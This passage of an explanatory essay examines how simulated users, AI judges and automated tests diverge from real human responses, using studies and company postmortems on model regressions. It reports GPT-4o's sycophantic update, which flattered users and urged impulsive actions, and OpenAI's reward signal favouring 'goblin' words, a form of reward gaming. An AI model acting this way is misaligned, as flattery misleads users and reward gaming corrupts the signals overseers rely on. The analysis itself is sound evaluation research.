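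Asking better questions might reduce the first loss. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot designed to seek context from people with their own health questions. It asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for an ordinary chatbot. Participants preferred it, but that doesn't show they made better decisions, and extra questions may not help people choose among the suggestions at the end.

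### Simulated customers are too easy

Customer service is a better-studied case, thanks to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. A simulated customer gets written instructions, such as to book a particular flight, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same.

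*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, who covered all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

Differences in the conversations may explain this. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might say only that she needed help with a return. People also complained more, while some simulators politely tried another approach when things went wrong. An agent tested with these simulators gets little practice at getting information from an impatient customer.

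The team combined its measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a simulator how people behave made some of its habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

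AI ratings of the conversations were also too high. When GPT-5.1 filled in the participants' survey about the same conversations, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. But it gave slightly lower ratings than the participants did for whether the agent had completed the task.

The database check often disagreed with the participants too. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 71% successful. Of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the check or the participants can be wrong. Audits have found faults in this version of τ-bench, and a customer can be happy with a conversation that left the wrong entry in the database.

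### When errors cancel out

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. To choose the tasks, they ran each one five times with a simulated customer and took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

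The simulated success rate on this set is therefore 50% by design, close to the 45.2% rate with American participants. But within individual levels of difficulty, the simulated rate was off by 15 points on average. People succeeded 31% of the time where the simulation had always failed, and only 39% of the time where it had succeeded three times in five.

The first gap is probably exaggerated. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have failed every time by chance. The second gap is harder to explain by chance, though each level has only three tasks.

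A developer who tested only with the simulator would also have missed differences between real users. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20 points compared with 12 for the first. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was 19 points, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group.

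Results also depend on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgrades the simulator between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Training simulators on real users

Developers train ordinary chatbots to be helpful and thorough, which prepares them poorly to play customers who are not. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained to act as users matched human behaviour better than assistants told to role-play as users.

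*AutoSim* (2026) studied simulated users in conversational search, where people look for information by talking to a system. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored at least 0.85 with every prompt tested. After the researchers fine-tuned the simulator on real users' behaviour, the score fell to 0.45, and a person reading full dialogues couldn't tell real from simulated either.

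The change affected the test's results for the search system. On turns where real users found nothing relevant, the prompted simulator found a relevant passage 57% of the time, probably because it asked better questions than the real users did. Only the fine-tuned version avoided this bias. Even without a persona, AutoSim's relevance judgments ranked search systems in broadly the same order as official human assessments. A simulator may therefore be good enough to compare systems before it can estimate how well any of them will serve people.

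*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) converts recorded sessions into numerical descriptions of users, then turns these into instructions for an ordinary model, without fine-tuning. On a newer version of τ-bench, its simulated customers came closer than other persona-based ones to the success rates and kinds of failure seen with real people. The method also worked for maths tutoring, document writing and casual conversation, although it drew mostly on customer support data.

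The best evidence that realism matters comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which trained assistants against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained against a role-playing model was no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons. One trained against a simulator fine-tuned on human messages won 58%. Using a larger model improved the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-playing one.

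Specialised training doesn't guarantee a good simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour, and these scored below most of the general-purpose models. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Newer models are better but still fall short of real users. UserLM-2.0, the cheap simulator in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, passed a naturalness test in 72% of conversations, while real conversations always passed.

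### How to check a simulator

Many developers check simulated users by asking people whether the simulations seem realistic. Raters gave the simulated patients in *VeriSim* (2026) 4.05 out of 5 for realism, and ImpactBench chose Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulated user after five experts rated six candidates. A simulated user that sounds natural can still lead to the wrong conclusion about the system being tested, for example if it accepts work that a real person would send back.

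Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether more formal checks would catch such problems. They planted ten faults in simulated users, one at a time, including pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work and favouring a particular agent. Of four existing sets of checks, two caught six of the faults, one caught five and one caught none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked. Some combined scores were higher for simulated users that accepted broken work.

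The team's checks caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the same researchers designed both the faults and the checks. Their more informative result comes from comparing six simulators on 351 real sessions. One simulator ranked agents most accurately, but a different one behaved most like real users, so a developer has to decide which matters more for a given test.

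*SimulatorArena* (2025) directly tests whether assistants get similar ratings and results with simulated and real users. Its 909 human conversations about maths tutoring and document writing include the participants' ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used this data to show that its trained simulators' ratings matched people's better than those of prompted models.

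Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. They also advise keeping the conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to test it. Bean and colleagues' results suggest also recording what people decide after the conversation, because most of the relevant conditions disappeared at that stage.

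## What can be learned only by reading, hearing or handling the output in person?

Suppose the furniture shop's customer reads the agent's reply, frowns and goes back to the start of a sentence. Her confusion is a response, and an eye tracker's log of where she looked is a recording of that response. If a simulated user says the sentence might confuse people, that is a prediction, which is only a guess. The response and the recording are evidence of how the reply came across, although the log shows only that she went back, not why.

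*Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026) used recordings of laughter at live shows to test how well a program could predict whether a new laugh would begin within two seconds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.554 from the comedian's words and 0.643 from the audience's recent laughter. Adding the words and video to the laughter history raised the score by only 0.004. Recent laughter was the best predictor, and no script contains it. A stronger model might get more from the words, but it would still be predicting the audience's laughter rather than observing it.

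### Eye movements and brain signals

Some of the most detailed evidence on reading comes from sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Most readers first assume that the hiker found a dog, then have to rethink when they reach "was". One theory holds that such difficulty depends only on how unexpected the word is. Researchers measure this as surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

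A word to which a language model gives a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory on 368 readers, who read difficult sentences and clearer versions of them while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Using 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models, the team measured how surprisal related to reading behaviour in ordinary sentences from news and novels. They then used that relationship to predict how much extra trouble the difficult sentences would cause. The table gives averages for three kinds of misleading sentence.

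| Effect of the misleading wording | Readers | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the key word, when readers then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back from the key word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in looking back from the next word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time before getting past the key word, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Extra time before getting past the next word, when readers looked back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

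The models predicted the short pauses well and the rereading badly. Even on a generous reading of the data, explaining the last row would require a difference of about 34 bits between the misleading and clear versions. The model with the strongest link between surprisal and rereading assigned no single word more than 25 bits. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took 802 ms to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in misleading ones. No rule based on surprisal alone, even a curved one, could fit both kinds of sentence.

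These were old models, such as GPT-2, and none had more than 12 billion parameters. The larger ones predicted even less difficulty, which suggests that scale alone won't fix the problem. But the study tested only word probabilities and didn't ask the models which sentences confuse people. A current model would probably recognise these well-known constructions.

Everyday instructions may be harder. The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives the example of an instruction for fitting a shelf that doesn't make clear whether to drill before or after locating the wall stud, which a simulated user might not find confusing. This is a plausible extension of the reading study, which didn't test it.

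Readers who look back at earlier text aren't always confused. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 38 students as they read pairs of short chatbot answers and rated which they preferred, producing a dataset called GREAT. Gaze correlated only weakly with the ratings. On the roughly 30% of the data with strong preferences, a small model using the text alone picked the preferred answer 60.1% of the time. Adding gaze data raised this to 63.9% at best, a gain that only just reached statistical significance.

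The text-only model was also easy to beat, since it relied on LLaMA-7B, which is weak by current standards. The answers came from MT-Bench, where GPT-4's judgments had already agreed well with people's, so gaze might add nothing to a good AI judge.

The study's main analyses predicted the preferences that other people had given for MT-Bench, not the students' own. Three gaze measures together explained 9.9% of the variation in those preferences, compared with 6.2% for a measure of how predictable the text was and 11.9% for all the measures combined. Higher-rated answers drew more backward eye movements, which the team interprets as deeper engagement. But longer answers give readers more to look back at, and the analysis didn't adjust for length. Readers may also look back because they are confused, so a developer would have to ask them why they did.

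Brain signals are limited in a different way, because they are evidence of whether someone noticed a fault, and a description that fools its reader may leave little trace. In Zhu, Zhong and colleagues' *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people looked at pictures, read AI-written descriptions one word at a time, and judged whether each description matched its picture. They were right 84% of the time. Early signals associated with attention were stronger for false words that participants caught than for true words or for false words they missed. Programs that used the signals to detect errors also did worse on the errors people had missed.

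### Social scenes on video

People can usually tell at a glance whether two others are talking or just standing near each other. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked volunteers to rate three-second clips of two people on questions such as whether they were facing each other and whether the interaction seemed positive. The volunteers largely agreed with one another. The researchers then had more than 350 AI models predict the ratings, and none matched the volunteers' consistency, according to Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*. The language models generally did better than the image and video models, but they worked from captions that people had written, so a person had already interpreted the scene.

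Some of the models were several years old, and the researchers left out the latest ones from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

The video models had the same clips as the volunteers, so access to the footage wasn't the problem. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) proposes that people use the positions of bodies in three dimensions, and that most vision models fail to extract these positions. Video models can learn to see the scenes more as people do if they are trained on recorded human responses. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), researchers used 250 clips and collected 49,484 judgments of which clip in a set was the odd one out. Video models trained on these judgments closed the gap with a language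 model that read captions, and the improvement carried over to abstract animations they hadn't seen.

### AI judges compared with listeners and viewers

An AI judge given a sound file may hardly use it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, tested five open models on 2,748 clips of AI-generated music that 14 experts had rated. The best judge's quality scores correlated at 0.31 with the experts' average, while a single expert's scores correlated at 0.61 with those of the other experts.

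The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they swapped a clip for another made from the same prompt, only two of the five judges gave quality scores that clearly followed the music they heard. When the judges had to choose between two clips, four of them usually chose by position, picking the same slot in 69–99% of pairs after the clips swapped places. Rewording the instruction raised one judge's correlation with the experts from 0.00 to 0.25.

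The best judge reached 0.67 on a second collection, of longer songs, so these judges don't always perform poorly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested no closed commercial models. The experts' agreement dropped to 0.25 among clips from the same music generator, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for small differences.

Speech gives a cleaner test, because the same words can call for different replies depending on tone of voice. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) used two recordings of each utterance that differed only in emotion, with a reply written to suit each. A judge heard one recording and chose between the two replies, so guessing would score 50%. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.3%, about the same as the median human listener at 63%.

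The gap between the listeners and the AI judges appeared in longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user's voice turned frustrated. The listeners scored 87.5–93.9%, and no AI judge scored above 54.5%. Only five people took this test and one was an author, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the judges could hear more than their verdicts showed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% when it was given both recordings of the same utterance and asked to match them to the replies. When it heard only one recording, as a judge normally would, it had often failed to use the tone. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports a related problem, that general audio models guessed the speaker's tone from the words. It introduces a judge that first labels the tone from the voice.

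*SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) gives evidence more favourable to AI judges. People compared 416 pairs of spoken responses, and an AI judge's rankings of the systems correlated with theirs at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. But a judge can rank systems correctly while misjudging many individual replies.

Comedy is harder to assess because people disagree so much. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,947 rounds of an online game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a joke. The models chose the player's card 13–18% of the time. Chance is 10%, and choosing whichever card was most popular overall would have scored 19%. Any two models chose the same card in 21–45% of rounds, partly because they shared a preference for certain topics and favoured certain positions in the list. The data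 don't show how often two people would choose the same card, so it is unknown how far the models' scores fall below human level.

In *HumorGen* (2026), three human raters all agreed on only 31.7% of pairs of jokes, compared with the 25% expected by chance. *HumorRank* (2026) found that on close pairs, AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. An AI judge of comedy may therefore score low because people themselves don't agree on which joke is funnier.

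Differences in taste don't explain every error. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, had Japanese raters and three models from mid-2025 score answers in an improvised comedy game from 0 to 4. Some of the answers were good jokes written for a different prompt, so they made no sense. The human raters gave these an average of 0.7 for funniness, while the models gave them 2.2 to 3.3.

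All these comparisons used written jokes. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) describes earlier experiments with a robot comedian in which the timing of its gaze and gestures affected how much a live audience laughed and smiled. A judge that reads only the script cannot observe the delivery.

AI judges of visual design have done better on overall impressions than on details. In Deng, Li and colleagues' *AUV-Bench* (2026), 12 models agreed moderately well with professional designers' ratings of 1,395 web pages. The researchers also planted faults in copies of some pages. The models had to pick out the damaged copy, name the kinds of fault and mark every affected area, and the best model did all three correctly only 24.7% of the time. That standard is strict, since one misplaced mark fails the whole answer.

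Newer models are closing some of the gap with human raters. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), agreement with the majority of human raters rose from a kappa of 0.48 for GPT-5.4 to 0.59 for GPT-5.5, while human experts reached 0.72 with one another. *UXBench* (2026), whose human comparison had only six participants, recommends automated scores for broad screening and people for close rankings and for deciding whether a repaired page feels better to use.

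### Trying to do the work

Written instructions can look complete to a judge and still fail when a beginner follows them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of practical laboratory work with 153 people who had little experience. Over eight weeks, one group could use the internet and AI models, and the other could use the internet but not AI models.

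| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people in the AI group thought less of the models' help by the end than near the start.

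Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't separate the effects of lacking practical skill, getting poor advice and having trouble asking the right questions. The models it used are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and mostly very small or short.

Results from computer-based work are much more positive. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed those without it on 7 of 8 benchmarks. The two studies differed in their participants and tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that physical work made the difference. Still, a developer can't assume that gains on computer-based tasks will carry over to physical work.

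### Does text leave out what bodies make obvious?

We might expect such gaps because people rarely mention what is obvious to anyone with a body, just as specialists leave out what their readers already know. A caption might mention a low wall in a park but not that a tired visitor could sit on it. If nearly all captions leave this out, a model trained on pictures and text will have few examples to learn from, even with many more captions.

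Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, compared how 18 models and 2,043 people described 40 unpublished photographs across 15 tasks. The models came close to human answers when naming objects or the type of place. They did worst when describing what a person could do there, such as where to sit or how to guide a blind person through the scene. Better prompts and explicit spatial information didn't remove the gap, and newer models did no better than older ones. The team also found that collections of image captions contain little language about what a viewer could do.

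The test measured how closely the models' descriptions resembled people's, relative to how much people's own descriptions varied. A model could therefore score badly for suggesting a good seat that few people would mention. The researchers checked whether the gap came from writing style and concluded that style alone did not explain it, but they didn't have anyone try the seats.

One reply is that language carries more bodily knowledge than this argument allows. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people blind from birth organise colours much as sighted people do. Another is that developers needn't rely on captions, because cameras, microphones and motion sensors can record much of what people see, hear and do. The video models that learned from human judgments show how much a modest amount of such data can help.

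This second reply is strongest for things that vary little between people and occasions, such as whether a wall is low enough to sit on. Once researchers have recorded enough examples, a model may judge new ones well. The reply is weaker for reactions to a particular new output. A camera in the customer's kitchen could record her struggling to fit the replacement leg, but only after the shop had sent it.

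## When have people noticed problems that automated tests had passed?

AI companies usually test a new version on stored questions, try it on staff and sometimes on a small share of users, and then release it to everyone. Several times since 2025, people have complained about faults that these checks missed. In the best-documented cases, the company later published what it had tested, what people reported and what it found.

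### An update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

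The tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI also had staff who knew its standards for model behaviour talk to the model. They were *unprimed reviewers*, meaning that nobody had explicitly asked them to look for the fault in question, which was sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

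OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, began the rollback on 28 April, and later called the release "the wrong call".

The users in the A/B test were people too, and they had liked the model, so this isn't simply a case of people noticing what metrics missed. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in such tests, and it had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test that counts approval. The staff were assessing whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not whether users liked it.

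The staff's warning was also vague. OpenAI did not publish how many of them felt this way, or how often they had said the same about updates that turned out fine. If they describe half of all models as slightly off, the remark is a poor guide to which releases to stop.

An AI judge could probably have caught much of this fault, since the flattery was in the replies. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The judge of the coffee-ordering agent had a similar gap in its rubric. Only the effects on users, such as whether somebody acted on an impulse the model had encouraged, could not have been observed before people used it.

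### Three bugs in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse or inconsistent answers. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), confirmed two bugs on 9 September. The first affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and more requests from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

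By 17 September, Anthropic had identified three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models across several kinds of hardware, according to its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Anthropic's evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on the episode, Willison quotes the company's explanation, part of which was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A small test may also miss such a bug. If a bug spoils one answer in 100, a test of 500 questions would contain about five spoiled answers, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce 10,000 of them.

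These users noticed a real problem without being told what to look for, though many were apparently wrong about the cause. The Decoder reported speculation that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly swapped them. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, a claim outsiders can't fully check. It credited detailed reports from users with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

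### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial fault, but it explains unusually clearly how people went from noticing it to measuring it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

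OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more of the creatures, and this time the company looked for the source. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. By those figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

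OpenAI then examined the reward signal it had used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. The use of these words had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. This automated signal had helped cause the fault, so its high scores could not have revealed it.

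Users first complained about overfamiliarity, which they could do without knowing how common goblins were. Word counts showed how common they were, where they were concentrated and which reward to remove, but somebody first had to suggest counting them. Counts also need interpretation. When OpenAI looked for other creatures, it classed raccoons and pigeons as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

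### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude, had got worse. At first the company had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, traces the problems to three changes.

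| Change | Dates | Checks before release | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default (medium effort instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users said the tool felt less intelligent |
| Claude Code clears old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition |
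| The system prompt limits the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | No decline over several weeks of testing | Anthropic ran broader tests |

Only the second change is a clear case of people noticing what the tests had missed. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so Claude has a record on later turns of why it made an edit. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, a bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

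Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for them to reproduce. One was an internal test of message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public versions.

The tests had detected the loss from the first change. Anthropic accepted slightly worse results because high effort sometimes kept people waiting so long that the tool appeared frozen. Users later told the company they preferred the better results by default. A test could measure both the loss and the time saved, but Anthropic still had to learn which mattered more to its users.

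The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final replies, unless a task needed more. After user reports prompted an investigation, Anthropic found the problem by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limit took effect more than a month after the complaints began and lasted four days, so it can't explain most of them.

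### An analysis with some of the evidence missing

Some users took their own measurements. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, she argued that Claude had been reasoning much less since February, and that it had begun stopping too early and editing code before researching the problem.

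Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that a recent change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface. He said Claude still reasoned, but the session files saved on a user's computer no longer contained the reasoning. Claude itself had written the report from those files, according to a commenter who quoted it in *Issue*, another Hacker News thread. If Cherny is right, an AI judge mistook reasoning missing from the record for reasoning that never happened. Judges made a similar mistake with Shah and colleagues' incomplete register of internet standards.

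Cherny's objection doesn't apply to the tool calls, which remained in the files. Cherny also acknowledged two changes that would have affected how much Claude reasoned: a February change that let the model decide how long to think, and the lower default effort in March. So Laurenzo had good reason to think that Claude Code was behaving differently, but the estimated fall in reasoning, about 67% by late February, may be far too high. That estimated fall also predates all three changes that Anthropic later blamed.

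### Could a better AI reviewer have caught the bug?

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated Code Review tool on the code changes that had introduced the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the code repositories it needed for complete context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The difference between the models is evidence that ability mattered, but the evidence that access mattered is less direct. Anthropic responded by adding support for more repositories to the tool, which suggests that the original review had lacked some of the relevant code. The bug arose from the way several systems interacted, so a reviewer would plausibly need the code for all of them. But the company did not report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, a comparison that would isolate the effect of access.

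Anthropic also knew that these changes contained a bug. It did not publish how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on sound code, or whether the model found the bug on every attempt. A reviewer that flags something in every change would pass this back-test but be of little use to a programmer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only people could have found the bug, because a stronger model given more of the code caught it without any reports from users.

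### Complaints with less behind them

Companies tend to publish long accounts of complaints that turned out to be justified, so the cases above are a biased sample. Other waves of complaints have ended with no confirmed fault, or only a small one.

In August 2024, many users agreed with a Reddit post claiming that Claude had become much less capable. According to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the system that runs it. The article suggests that users had grown used to the model and expected more of it, and that its answers naturally vary.

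This is probably what happened, but nobody outside Anthropic confirmed it. A company's early failure to find a fault is also weak evidence, since Anthropic could not at first reproduce the Claude Code problems either. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) offered the same explanation, that users were getting used to the model, a week before Anthropic confirmed the three changes.

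OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a better-documented example. After OpenAI launched a new model for it in September 2025, more and more users said that Codex was performing worse. The company's usage and main product metrics did not immediately show a problem, but a team of engineers spent a week working only on the complaints. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), they moved all staff onto the same setup as customers, traced individual complaints to the hardware involved and tested every recent version of the program.

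They found several small faults, but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and Codex became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. One bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex with more complicated setups than before, which may have made their results worse even where OpenAI had changed nothing.

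Users complained that tasks were taking much longer, though OpenAI's figures showed that delays had fallen over time. The complaints were justified in a few of the reported sessions, where the model had been retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, but those sessions weren't typical.

Numbers posted in support of a complaint can be wrong too. On 12 April 2026, the account behind the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The software researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. VentureBeat reported that on the six tasks both runs shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By the day of the announcement, Anthropic had undone the first two Claude Code changes and had not yet made the third.

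Many complaints are never confirmed or refuted. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said the model had started giving shorter reasoning and ignoring instructions that week, while another had noticed no drop in quality.

### Noticing a fault and measuring it

These cases can't show how reliably users spot faults. That would require knowing how many waves of complaints had no fault behind them and how many faults nobody noticed. The second number is especially hard to get because a fault that neither tests nor people catch leaves no report to investigate.

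Chance alone can produce a lot of sincere complaints. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks and never changes, and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. In a given week, about 3% of users will see it succeed 12 times or fewer, a success rate of 60% or lower. Among 100,000 users, that is about 3,200 people. If a few hundred of them post that the model has gotten worse, they will find plenty of others who agree.

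Probably no one could have detected a decline as small as the 3% drop in Anthropic's broader tests from their own success rate. If that rate fell from 80% to 77%, a user would need roughly 2,900 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test.

People are better at noticing distinctive faults. A programmer can notice during a single task that Claude has forgotten why it made an edit, or that Codex has switched to Korean halfway through a sentence, and one clear example can be enough to start an investigation. The main strength of unprimed reviewers is probably that they can report kinds of fault that nobody thought to list. Working out how often a fault happens, and whether a recent change caused it, takes logs and controlled tests.

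Users can also be right that a model has become worse at their work when its average score has risen. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared OpenAI models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, asking each model every question 50 times. When the overall score on a benchmark rose between versions, the newer model still did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions, and when the overall score fell, it did reliably better on up to 10.7%. Somebody whose work resembles the questions on which the model got worse would correctly report a decline that a company looking only at the average would miss.

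A large number of complaints isn't necessarily strong evidence, because people read each other's posts. The first few users to describe Claude Code as forgetful were probably reporting their own experience. By mid-April, posts about its decline had spread so widely that many users were probably watching for signs of it, and they may have blamed ordinary mistakes on a change. The Reddit user who posted in 2024 argued that "too many people are agreeing with me" for Anthropic to ignore the problem. Ten users who separately describe the same odd symptom, with examples that engineers can reproduce, may be more informative than thousands who agree with a popular post.

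An outside record of changes can help check a suspicion that a company has altered a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens. By comparing each set of 24 samples with the next, the researchers detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents.

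A shift in these probabilities is evidence of a change, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. The method also works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. It would not have caught the Claude Code faults, because they were in the product built around the model, and the check would have monitored Anthropic's API, which was unaffected.

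## When do human reactions mislead?

Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Their ratings were good evidence of how the conversations felt, but not of whether the conversations helped them.

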